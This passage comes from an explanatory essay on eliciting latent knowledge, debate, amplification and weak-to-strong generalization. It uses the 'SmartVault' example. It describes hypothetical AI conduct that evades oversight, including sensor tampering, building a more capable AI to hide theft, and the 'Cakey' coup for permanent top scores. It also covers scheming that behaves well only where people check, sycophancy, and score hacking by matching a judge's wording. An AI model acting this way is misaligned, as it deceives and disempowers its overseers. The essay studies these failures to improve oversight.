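But it relies on counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. These are relatively easy to evaluate when your own AI chose the advertisement, because it compared several and predicted the results. If a rival chose it, your AI has to work out what else the rival might have done, and it may know only that a clever rival exists. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible but far from certain that such abstract knowledge would be enough, and say that answering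 these questions may be a step beyond ELK. It also isn't clear that the answers are basic facts like the location of the diamond, because a question such as "What would I believe in five years if I had seen a different advertisement?" is about something that never happened.

The comparison must also cover the right alternatives. Suppose two marketers both want paperclips, and either would persuade you if the other failed. Changing one marketer's choice doesn't change what you end up believing, so the verdicts all seem to agree. The AI would have to change both choices together.

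Averaging over possible futures discards rare good influences along with rare bad ones. For example, it would discard a friend's excellent argument if you would hear it in only one future out of a thousand. You could prevent this by deciding in advance that you want to hear from this friend, but averaging alone doesn't distinguish helpful arguments from manipulative ones.

Averaging can go wrong even without manipulation. Suppose people think clearly only in air much like today's, and other mixtures slowly drive them mad without any obvious symptoms. If the AI averages over many possible atmospheres, most verdicts will come from people who have gone mad. The proposed correction is to give extra weight to conditions like those humans are adapted to. The AI would have to judge which conditions matter, but it could be cautious and change things slowly, and no opponent would be trying to exploit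 its mistakes.

Your own AI might also manipulate people. If it judged each plan by how pleased people would be afterwards, manipulation might be the simplest way to score well, because delighting people with their situation may be much easier than earning them real influence in a competitive economy. Christiano and colleagues would therefore have people in one possible future judge a different one, using the AI's honest predictions about it. A plan would then not score higher for making the people in its own future easy to please.

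This protects people only as far as the outside judge can evaluate what they see. Anyone who hasn't seen the advertisement can tell that a life devoted to paperclips is a strange result. But if the other future had unfamiliar technology and customs, the judge might rely on how happy its inhabitants seemed, and manipulation could have produced that happiness. Handing over to near-future delegates should reduce this problem, because each delegate judges a world only slightly different from their own.

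### Questions nobody thinks to ask

Even an honest answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" can be wrong. Suppose a plan permanently takes over every sensor and makes each one show what it would have shown if the vault had done nothing. From then on, the real diamond has no effect on anything the predictor has to forecast. An efficient predictor might stop tracking it and use the same variable for the diamond in the fake picture. An honest reporter would look up that variable and answer yes, even if a thief had taken the real diamond.

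By the signs of knowledge that Christiano and colleagues list, this predictor no longer knows where the diamond is, so its wrong answer doesn't violate their success condition. The owner can still discover the problem by asking whether the sensors will keep showing what is in the room. The predictor must have information about the tampering, because it can safely stop tracking the real diamond only if the tampering will last.

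Suppose the plan instead builds a second AI that is more capable than the predictor. The predictor can tell that the cameras will look normal afterwards, but not what this AI will do. Similarly, a beginner playing chess against the world champion can't predict the champion's moves but knows who will win. The predictor may never work out whether the second AI tampers with the sensors, so asking it about tampering no longer helps. The owner has to ask whether the plan creates an AI that could tamper with the sensors.

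A suitable question can expose either plan, but the question about a second AI is less directly related to the diamond than the question about sensors, and other plans may require questions that are even less related. To learn about a familiar object, the owner has to understand everything that could stop the predictor from tracking it.

One reply is that an AI that doesn't know the diamond is gone can't be using that knowledge against anyone. This is persuasive if the same network makes the plans and the predictions. If they are separate, the planner may know something that the predictor doesn't. Developers could reduce this gap by letting the reporter read the planner's internal state too, or by having the planner and predictor share most of their computation. Neither would help if the planner is a simple search, because the search can find a plan that loses the diamond without anything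 in the system knowing what is wrong with it.

The owner could also adopt broad rules, such as rejecting any plan that creates a new AI or permanently changes a sensor. They don't require the owner to foresee the particular trick, but they rule out many harmless plans.

### Consequences the AI never worked out

The Hawaii chaff flower died out because people were building things nearby without thinking about the flower. johnswentworth (2022), in *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*, expects powerful AI to endanger people in the same way. An AI might remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it causes rust and fires, without ever having a thought about killing people that an overseer could find. To recognize the danger, the overseer would have to predict the consequences of a very complicated plan without help.

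Several readers of the post disagreed. Buck thought an AI was much less likely to seize a great deal of power if it wasn't thinking about how to deceive people, since people would be trying to notice. Buck would ask the AI, every five minutes if necessary, whether letting it run will end with people losing power. Rohin Shah pointed out that an AI on computers that people can switch off has to avoid many easy plans that would give it away, such as openly asking for more resources. Overseers could look for whatever led it to avoid them. But johnswentworth thought that even a mildly superhuman AI could largely ignore human resistance, much as someone who knows which official to persuade can ignore a small protest in the wrong place.

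According to johnswentworth, asking an AI questions could fail because nobody asks, because the AI doesn't answer from its own model of the world, or because people don't know which questions matter. A solution to ELK would make the AI answer from its own model, and johnswentworth expects people to use a solution if it performs well enough, but they still might not know what to ask. Even a broad question like "Will we be happy with the outcome?" leaves out effects that people will never notice but would object to if they did.

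Another reader, leogao, distinguished between an AI that knows its plan will cause extinction and doesn't care, and one that hasn't realised. ELK would get only the first to report the danger, because the second doesn't know about it. If an AI expects people to shut it down when they learn about a harm, honest reporting could also give it a reason to look for plans whose harm it can't foresee.

People could respond by making the AI work out more of the consequences. Developers could train a predictor like the SmartVault's to forecast oxygen meter and thermometer readings, food supplies, and death rates. The predictor can't forecast the oxygen meter well without working out what happens to the oxygen, and people can then ask the reporter whether the meter will be accurate. This covers only harms that people can list, but a plan would have to be very unusual to kill everyone while leaving all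 of these measurements normal.

Donald Hobson argued that a superhuman AI would consider human extinction anyway, because extinction would affect so many other things. The full reply from johnswentworth was "Lazy data structures," in which a program calculates a value only when something needs it. Whether a real AI would skip calculating whether humans survive probably depends on how much people can affect its plans, and the two sides disagree about that.

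### Honest answers that are mistaken

Even an AI that has worked out an answer can be wrong. If it gives each of 100 plans a 99% chance of keeping the diamond safe, and its probabilities are reliable, the owner should expect about one plan to fail. The owner can then decide whether that risk is acceptable.

Searching for the option with the best forecast can make the risk much higher than it looks. In an auction, the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win and pay too much, which economists call the winner's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect when a system generates many outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one. The more outputs the system compares, the more likely it is to keep one whose score is much too high.

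Choosing the plan with the highest probability would introduce no extra error if each probability already took proper account of everything the AI knew, including how easily it might be wrong about plans of that kind. The danger comes from mistakes that the AI doesn't know it makes. Honesty doesn't remove these mistakes, and a wide search will tend to find them.

### A thousand plans

In an example with invented numbers, the SmartVault's search produces 1,000 plans. Of these, 80 tamper with the camera, 20 do slow harm that nobody can name, and 900 are harmless. An owner who picks a plan at random has a 10% chance of picking a bad one.

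Honest answers remove the 80 that tamper. The other 920 pass every question that the owner can think of, including the 20 that do slow harm. The chance of picking a harmful plan at random is now

20 / 920 ≈ 2.2%.

That is a large improvement, but an owner who did this every night with new plans would more likely than not pick a harmful one within 32 nights.

But the SmartVault picks the plan with the highest score, so the important question is how the 20 harmful plans score. Suppose harmless plans are equally likely to score anything from 0 to 95 out of 100, because protecting the diamond properly has some cost. The harmful plans avoid part of that cost, and are equally likely to score anything from 50 to 100. Each harmful plan then has a 1 in 10 chance of beating every possible harmless plan. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

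1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

The risk increases with the number of plans that the owner compares:

| Plans compared, out of the 920 | Chance that the best-looking one is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 6% |
| 100 | 23% |
| All 920 | 88% |

The share of harmful plans is the same in every row. Only the amount of searching has changed.

The result depends heavily on the assumed scores, especially on whether harmful or harmless plans are more common among the very highest. If both kinds had the same distribution of scores, the risk would stay at 2.2% however many plans the owner compared. If harmful plans tended to score worse, comparing more plans would lower the risk.

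Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, make this precise for systems that generate N candidates and keep the one with the highest score. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of candidates that outscore a share u of all candidates. Then

average quality of the winner = ∫ Q(u) × N × uᴺ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1.

As N grows, nearly all the weight moves to values of u close to 1. With 64 candidates, the winner has almost an even chance of coming from the top 1% of the score range. A score can therefore be accurate for most candidates and still lead to bad choices. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, the score had a ranking accuracy of 83%, but widening the search eventually made the results worse.

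How bad this becomes depends on how often the score is wildly wrong. Write a plan's score as V + X, where V is its true value and X is the error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives conditions under which demanding ever higher scores stops helping. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) contains a proof that if V and X are independent, and extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme values, then

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

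Here E[V] is the average value of all plans, and the left-hand side is the average value of plans that score at least t. A plan with a very high score would on average be no better than one picked at random. Gui and colleagues show that such a plan can be worse than random if the errors are largest for the worst candidates, even when extreme errors are rare. This might happen with a vault, because the plans that are hardest to evaluate could also be the most dangerous.

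A higher score can also come from wording that suits the judge. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case from a production system in which an AI judge checked the system's explanations against its grading criteria. A revised prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by using the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

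Measured failures are less common than the invented example might suggest. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a scoring model and a task, with 32 answers to each question. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six combinations, all of which involved writing code. Those failures could be serious. With one scoring model, choosing the top-scoring program out of 32 lowered the share of correct programs by about 17 percentage points compared with choosing at random. A powerful planner would compare far more than 32 options, and Gui and colleagues warn against assuming that a curve still rising at the end of the tested range will keep rising beyond it.

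Searching less would reduce the risk, but finding the right point to stop usually requires knowing the true quality of some candidates. Gui and colleagues, for example, need correct labels to set their limit, and nobody can label slow harms that have no name. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a cruder method that doesn't need labels, which is to choose at random from a set of actions that people already have reason to trust. This keeps the chance of a large error low even when nobody knows where the errors are.

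The owner could combine this with some searching by choosing at random from the better-scoring half of the 920 plans. Even if all 20 harmful plans were in that half, the risk would be 20 in 460, or about 4.3%. Choosing from the top tenth could raise the risk to about 22%. The owner gives up picking the very best plan in return for a limit on the risk that holds however the harmful plans score. But the limit is useful only if harmful plans are rare. If a clever AI wrote all 1,000 plans with some purpose of its own, the owner would have no reason to think only 20 were harmful.

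### Decisions that need reasons

People can make many value judgements without knowing the AI's reasons. If one plan makes the vault more secure and another lets the owner open it without a week's notice, the owner can choose between them using honest forecasts alone. The choice is harder when the plans differ in some important way that people have no concept of yet. The chain of delegates handles such choices by postponing them, which works as long as the AI can keep people's options open in the meantime. Some choices can't wait, such as whether to accept a permanent treaty that will bind everyone's descendants. People would have to decide without understanding the considerations that matter most, or refuse and accept the consequences.

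Slow harm is a problem even when everyone agrees about values. If the AI foresees the harm and people in the future would recognise it, honest forecasts of their reactions can reveal it now. Otherwise, a trial may not help, because the harm could take decades to appear. An understandable explanation of how the plan works might let somebody see the danger much sooner. Without one, the owner can favour plans that are easy to reverse, but this does little good if nobody notices the harm.

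The owner also has to decide how much to trust the AI's competence. An AI can honestly say "I expect this plan to work" and still be bad at predicting such things. For frequent tasks with quick results, a track record can replace reasons. After n successes and no failures, a person can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, so 3,000 nights without a failure would support a rate below 1 in 1,000. This assumes that tomorrow's plan is like the earlier ones. If it is the first of its kind and nobody can try it twice, the record provides little evidence about it, and the owner needs either a way to evaluate the AI's reasons or the willingness to turn the plan down.

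## Combining honest answers with debate and amplification

An owner who wants to act on unfamiliar plans needs a way to weigh reasons as well as facts. Honest answers could help debate and amplification do this, and these methods could also help people train an honest reporter.

### Honest answers as part of human feedback

ARC hopes to train AI systems by rewarding them for proposing actions that people like. If people knew everything the AI knew, this would be ordinary training on human ratings. Honest answers matter when they don't. In the SmartVault, training would go like this:

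1. The AI proposes a plan, and the predictor forecasts what would follow.
2. The owner asks the reporter about the consequences, such as whether the diamond will still be there and whether the camera will show the real room.
3. The owner scores the plan in the light of the answers.
4. Training makes the AI more likely to propose plans that score well.

The reporter supplies facts, and the owner uses them to score the plan. This can fail if the owner doesn't think of the right question, or if the plan's merits depend on reasons that a list of facts can't convey. The approach also takes people's wishes as they are, including the ones they would rather not have.

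How much the owner has to do depends on how ambitiously ELK is defined. With narrow ELK, the owner learns where the diamond will be but must still decide how much that matters. Under a more ambitious definition, an answer would count only if the owner correctly understood it. ELK would then provide most of what good feedback requires, and the rest of the scheme could be as simple as asking "Do you approve?" So the claim that ELK is all anyone needs can be true just because the definition of ELK includes solving the oversight problem. People in the hypothetical world have only narrow ELK.

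On AXRP, Barnes described an aim that both kinds of method share, which is that for everything a model knows, people should be able to extract it or create an overseer that knows it too. Barnes presented debate as an efficient way to do this. Narrow elicitation extracts one answer at a time and doesn't create such an overseer, so somebody still has to combine the answers.

### The Cakey plan

Christiano and colleagues sketch a fuller combination, using a deliberately silly example. Suppose the most efficient way to train extremely intelligent AI is to have it bake delicious cakes. An AI called Cakey gets a score from 1 to 10 for each cake it bakes. Once it is clever enough, it stages a coup and forces people to give it 10s forever. The plan is to obtain the skills and knowledge Cakey would have had, without training an AI that cares about cake scores.

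| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Where it could break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for instructions | Many possible instructions, and a person with AI helpers to follow them | Instructions that let this team bake as well as Cakey | The team can't use the best instructions |
| 2. Solve ELK | The model of the world that the instructions rely on | A translation into ideas such as "people" and "alive" | Training produces a human simulator |
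| 3. Score futures | Predicted futures, honest answers about them and a scoring rule | A score for each future | The team asks the wrong questions |
| 4. Train a new AI | The scores | A reward model, and an AI trained with it | The new AI behaves well only during training |

The search in step 1 combines amplification with imitative generalization, which looks for the changes to people's picture of the world that most improve their predictions. The most helpful instructions might be opaque. For example, "Run this physics simulation" could let the team predict exactly how a cake will turn out without mentioning anything recognisable as a person. The plan therefore needs ELK before anyone can score a future.

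The scoring rule roughly rewards keeping people safe, preserving their options and leaving the big decisions to people in the future. If two plans both earn a 10 for every cake, the team could ask whether the tasters would be safe if they gave a cake a 3. Christiano and colleagues think narrow answers to questions like this would be enough, and that much of the plan's difficulty lies in step 2. The same four steps could replace any other reward based on consequences, including rewards for tasks more useful than baking cakes.

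In the hypothetical world, step 2 is already complete, but steps 1 and 3 use amplification. Step 3 might work without it, because one person can apply a simple rule to simple facts, as long as they think of the right questions. Step 1 is harder to do without amplification. The team doesn't have to understand why the instructions work, but the instructions could be as large as a neural network, with thousands of helpers each applying a small part, and somebody has to make sure that the helpers do this properly. If nobody can, developers might have to train Cakey first and question it afterwards. They would get honest answers, but from an AI that already aims for high cake scores, which the plan was meant to avoid.

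In step 4, too, the new AI might score well and behave well throughout training, then seek power once people deploy it. Christiano and colleagues expect techniques for ELK to help here, because both problems require training that selects an honest model over another that does equally well. They also suggest using imitative generalization to learn what such an AI would know without creating it.

### Honest questions inside a debate

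Debate, like amplification, could also use a reporter. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues describe a debate between two powerful AIs about which of two possible future people the owner should trust with decisions. Each debater supports its predictions by asking the predictor questions through the reporter. This debate can stop at any question the reporter can answer, whereas an ordinary debate has to continue until it reaches a claim the judge can check.

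That could make some debates much shorter. As Xu pointed out to Ray, a debater might otherwise have to defend an enormous model of the world to show that the diamond is in the room. With an honest reporter, the debater would only need to ask one question. An honest reporter would also ease the hardest condition on prover-estimator debate, that the prover must know the answers to its subclaims all the way down to something a person can judge. But a claim that uses concepts people lack isn't a basic fact, so neither the judge nor the reporter can settle it.

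The debaters themselves could also answer the judge's questions honestly. Any conclusion about what this would achieve comes from reasoning about the definitions, not from experiments. Suppose the vault's AI defends a plan with a 100-step argument, and the judge can ask either debater about any step.

If a debater knows that step 43 is false, asking about step 43 reveals the error. The judge doesn't need to guess which step to ask about, since asking 100 short questions takes very little effort. But each step must be clear enough to count as a basic fact.

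If neither debater knows of a false step, both will honestly say so. How much this reassures the judge depends on how good the debaters are at noticing mistakes. Suppose the judge starts with a 50% chance that the argument contains a mistake, and the debaters would notice a mistake with probability q. After an honest "no",

chance of a mistake = (1 − q) / (2 − q).

When q is 0.99, the chance falls to about 1%. When q is 0.3, it falls only to 41%. In an obfuscated argument neither side can find the mistake, so q is 0 and the chance stays at 50%. Obfuscated arguments therefore remain a problem even with honest debaters, because honesty stops debaters from hiding the mistakes they find but doesn't help them find any.

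It may be better for the judge to ask about the conclusion, because a debater can have good reason to doubt a conclusion without knowing which step of the argument is wrong. For example, if the dispute is about whether the diamond will be on the pedestal tomorrow, and the AI knows that it won't, the owner can ask the AI and skip the debate.

| What the AI knows | What an honest answer gives | What is left to debate |
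|---|---|---|
| Which step is false | That step | Whether the conclusion survives without it |
| That the conclusion is false, where this is a basic fact | The conclusion | Nothing |
| That something is probably wrong somewhere | A low probability for the conclusion | How far to trust the estimate |
| Nothing that bears on the mistake | An honest "no" | Everything |

An AI with only a general suspicion is like the estimator in prover-estimator debate, except that an honest AI would report its suspicion without being rewarded for it. The probabilities it gives could still be badly wrong.

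Combining honest answers with debate helps most on questions that are partly factual. For example, whether a plan is worth its cost depends on what it costs and what it prevents, which the reporter can provide. It also depends on how to weigh those facts and what else to consider, which the debaters can argue about.

Even then, the debaters choose which facts to bring up. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a related freedom in a mathematical model. One AI reports a probability for each step of a long computation. A rival can challenge any report, and the judge then checks that step. Because the judge tolerates small errors, the AI can skew its reports to hint at something unrelated to the question and still win. Each hint is tiny, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose that the rival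 also look for skews that persist over many rounds. This gives the judge more work and limits only the strategy they studied.

A debater with an honest reporter could still mislead the judge by choosing which true facts to cite. It could cite twenty about the thefts a plan prevents and none about the guards it endangers. An opponent that wants to win will normally supply the missing facts. The judge is more likely to be misled if both debaters want the same thing from the judge, because then the judge has to think to ask about the guards.

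### How oversight could help train a reporter

A reporter learns to copy its evaluators if they make predictable mistakes. Debate could remove some of those mistakes before training starts, but experiments suggest it does so only under certain conditions. According to the review of earlier work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate beats listening to a single AI adviser when the debaters can see a text that the judge can't, but it doesn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when everyone has the same information.

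*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the case where the judge can see everything. A strong model solved programming problems or abstract visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no clear difference for the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

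Most of the improvement came from fewer approvals of wrong solutions, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in the three successful pairs, while false rejections stayed roughly flat. This is the right kind of improvement for training a reporter, because labeling a case "safe" when the diamond is gone teaches the reporter to imitate a fooled observer. A single critique produced nearly all of the improvement, and further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit.

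Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the judge tended to treat the critic's disagreement as testimony and checked much less. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. If the rule holds, complicated reasons would be a problem because the judge couldn't check them. But relying on testimony is reasonable when the critic is honest and well informed. The judge could then accept "this program fails on an empty list" without checking it, so some success at ELK might make debate useful to judges who are bad at verification.

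AI critics could also tell people when not to label a case. Christiano and colleagues suggest training a critic to point out ways in which a label might be wrong. People would then label only the cases they were still sure about, and training would penalise an answer only if it was clearly worse than some alternative. The target could be as strict as one error in a billion labels. They don't consider this extraordinary, because an AI that can predict both the truth and what people will believe should be able to identify fairly easily where the two differ. However, a sophisticated critic might be able to make people doubt anything, which would leave no labels to train on. Christiano and colleagues hope that debate or amplification would keep the critic honest.

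Assistants could also suggest questions the owner hadn't thought of, such as whether the plan in the earlier example would create a second AI able to tamper with the sensors. Suggesting a question is much easier to oversee than defending a plan, because a useless question wastes only a little time and the owner can act on the honest answer to a good one without trusting the assistant. However, an assistant may deliberately withhold a question that would expose the plan. Asking several assistants, and rewarding whichever one's question changes the owner's mind, would discourage this, but it still wouldn't produce questions about things people have no concept of.

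Christiano and colleagues would combine several of these ideas if they were given a powerful AI with very little time to prepare. They would push debate and amplification as far as possible to improve people's understanding, especially in cases designed to be tricky. They would withhold some of the training data from the predictor so that it couldn't reliably predict what the evaluators could detect. They would also train many reporters in different ways and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A faulty reporter will probably give the answer a fooled person would give, so a lone alarming answer is more likely to be right than the reassuring majority. This argument fails if training has rewarded any of the reporters for giving alarming answers or for disagreeing with the others.

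They think this might work in practice for straightforward cases, but expect it to fail for large models that search or learn internally, because these models could contain further knowledge that the reporter never learned to translate.

A more speculative proposal combines amplification with the penalties described earlier. If the training penalizes imitation heavily enough, even a dishonest reporter would have to contain an honest translator, along with some tricks for scoring well. Developers could then ask a person with AI helpers to score as well as possible in the same training, and search for the material that helps this team most. The search should find both the translator and the tricks. For real questions, the team would use the translator and ignore the tricks. Christiano and colleagues put the chance of improving the penalties enough for this at below 50%. The team would also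 need to be able to use what the search found, which is the same difficulty as in step 1 of the Cakey plan.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

At some point people will no longer be able to improve the labels and will have to rely on how a model generalizes from them. Researchers study this as weak-to-strong generalization. They train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels and hope it learns the idea behind the labels instead of the supervisor's mistakes. Ansh's *scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* treats this and scalable oversight as two approaches to the same problem. Scalable oversight strengthens the overseer, while weak-to-strong generalization gets more out of a weak one. Ansh thinks researchers should mix them freely.

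Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested a simple mixture:

1. Two copies of a model with 14 billion parameters argued for opposite answers to a question over three turns.
2. Four smaller models, with 7 billion parameters each, read the question along with a transcript of such a debate and learned from the correct answers.
3. The four models labelled new questions, and the larger model trained on the average of their labels.

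They measured the share of the gap recovered, as Mallen and colleagues did for probes. The floor here is the weak supervisor, a small model trained without debates, and the ceiling is the larger model trained on correct answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four question sets, with the share of the gap in brackets.

| Test | Weak supervisor | Student, ordinary labels | Student, labels made with debate | Ceiling |
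|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 90.0 | 91.5 (44%) | 92.6 (77%) | 93.4 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.0 | 88.0 (51%) | 88.7 (69%) | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | 87.5 | 88.2 (30%) | 88.8 (57%) | 89.8 |
| AnthropicHH (which replies people prefer) | 48.8 | 49.5 (35%) | 50.2 (70%) | 50.8 |

Debate raised the share of the gap recovered on every test, but the gaps were small, so accuracy rose by about one percentage point or less. On AnthropicHH, recovering 70% of the gap means very little because even the ceiling was barely better than guessing.

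The small models also learned to use the debates by training on correct answers, which nobody has in ELK for plans that fool everyone. And the debaters argued for false answers because the researchers told them to, not to hide what they knew. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate transcripts contain useful information than that debate extracts what a model would otherwise conceal.

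*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* instead proposes telling the model how good its evaluator is, by including a description of the evaluator in each training example. After training, people describe a better evaluator than any described in training. In the SmartVault, some training answers might include the description "judged by someone watching one camera" and others "judged by someone with AI assistants". The owner would then ask for the answer that would satisfy someone who knew exactly what had happened.

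One of the paper's two experiments used one-digit addition. A user proposed an answer, and the model said whether the answer was right. If it was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing with the user. The value of s was between 0.5 and 1.5 and represented how easily the evaluator was swayed. When s was above 1, the model earned more by agreeing than by telling the truth. After training, the researchers told the model that the evaluator couldn't be swayed at all.

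The model agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with about 48% for models trained without descriptions or with shuffled ones. Its overall accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% without descriptions. These are averages over nine training runs. The model learned to use the description in six of them and stayed about as sycophantic as before in the other three.

In the other experiment, a model was trained on political articles with a known slant, each labelled with that slant, and then had to write without bias. An AI grader rated 64.8% of its results even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels. The original model, before training on any of these articles, scored 82.0%, although it refused to answer more often. So the labels undid only part of the damage from the slanted articles.

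The addition experiment is closer to ELK, but its training already included evaluators who rewarded honesty, since telling the truth scored higher whenever s was below 1. Asking for an evaluator who couldn't be swayed was a modest extension of that training. In the SmartVault case, no evaluator in training would have known about a perfect theft. If asked to satisfy someone who knew everything, the model might answer as it would for the best-informed evaluator in its training and say that the diamond was safe. The method lets people ask for the truth, but it doesn't let them check whether the model interprets the request as they meant it.

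*Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post by a member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, makes a similar point about generalization. Relying on generalization for tasks that nobody can evaluate involves a "leap of faith". A superhuman model would probably recognize when people were doing this, and that would be a natural moment for it to act against them. The post therefore also suggests using generalization and scalable oversight to check each other. For instance, developers could train a model with scalable oversight and then test it with a reward model trained by generalization from human labels.

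With enough checks of this kind, the post argues, the model must either be truthful or be an extraordinarily consistent liar. Each new check raises the ability needed to lie consistently, and people only have to raise it beyond what their best models can do. Christiano and colleagues are less hopeful about consistency checks in the worst case, because they suspect that some way of cheating always exists. The difficulty of finding it may also depend mostly on how complicated people's picture of the world is, so it wouldn't increase as the predictor became more sophisticated. They admit that this argument is far from conclusive. If they are right, though, consistency checks protect people best against AIs of limited ability.

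### Which problem to attack first

This affects which of the two problems people should tackle first. In 2021, ARC planned to solve ELK in the worst case. The alternative is to use debate and similar methods to oversee weaker AIs, then have those AIs help solve alignment, including ELK, for stronger ones.

The main argument for starting with ELK is that the alternative needs time and restraint. The period in which AIs are useful researchers but still easy to oversee could be short if AI improves very quickly or competing developers don't coordinate. Christiano and colleagues add that work on ELK is useful even if it fails. People who know where ELK breaks down can better judge how far to trust debate, and doing some of the research in advance makes it easier to hand the rest to AIs whose abilities are uneven. A commenter on *elk shaving*, a post that dismisses ELK as too narrow, defended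 the problem by arguing that it is largely about overcoming the limits of debate and amplification. If so, anyone who starts with those methods would meet the same problem later.

The argument for starting with oversight is that aligning an automated alignment researcher should be easier than aligning superintelligence. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* roughly estimates that such a researcher would need less than 10,000 times the effective training compute of a human-level model, and superintelligence more than ten billion times. The post suggests that refined versions of existing methods might be enough for the smaller gap, and that people could run far more automated researchers than they could hire human ones. It also relies on research being easier to evaluate than to produce. Its example is weak-to-strong generalization, which Collin Burns proposed and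 colleagues quickly recognised as worth pursuing, although the post's author probably wouldn't have thought of it.

Ansh suggests making supervision easier still by training AIs in difficult fields where people can check the work, such as designing secure cryptography, and hoping that the results carry over to safety research. People could also use such fields to test the AIs that will do the research. But a scheming AI could probably tell cryptography from safety research, and might behave well only in the field that people can check.

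In the hypothetical world, starting with oversight works only if people can follow the reasons for a proposed solution to ELK. They may be able to do this even though they can't follow the reasons behind a powerful AI's plans, because the automated researchers would be weaker and could try to write for human readers. But even experienced researchers have struggled to agree about short safety proposals, which isn't encouraging. A method with a computer-checkable proof would be much easier to accept, but nobody has yet stated ELK precisely enough for such a proof.

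People don't have to solve either problem before starting on the other. A reporter that worked only on models of about human ability wouldn't be a solution in ARC's sense, but it could make automated researchers easier to supervise. People could ask such a researcher whether it had altered any results, or whether it knew of a case in which its new training method produced a dishonest reporter. An honest "yes" to the second question would save them from a bad method, but an honest "no" would reassure them only as far as the researcher was good at finding such cases, and the most important cases involve AIs more capable than the researcher.
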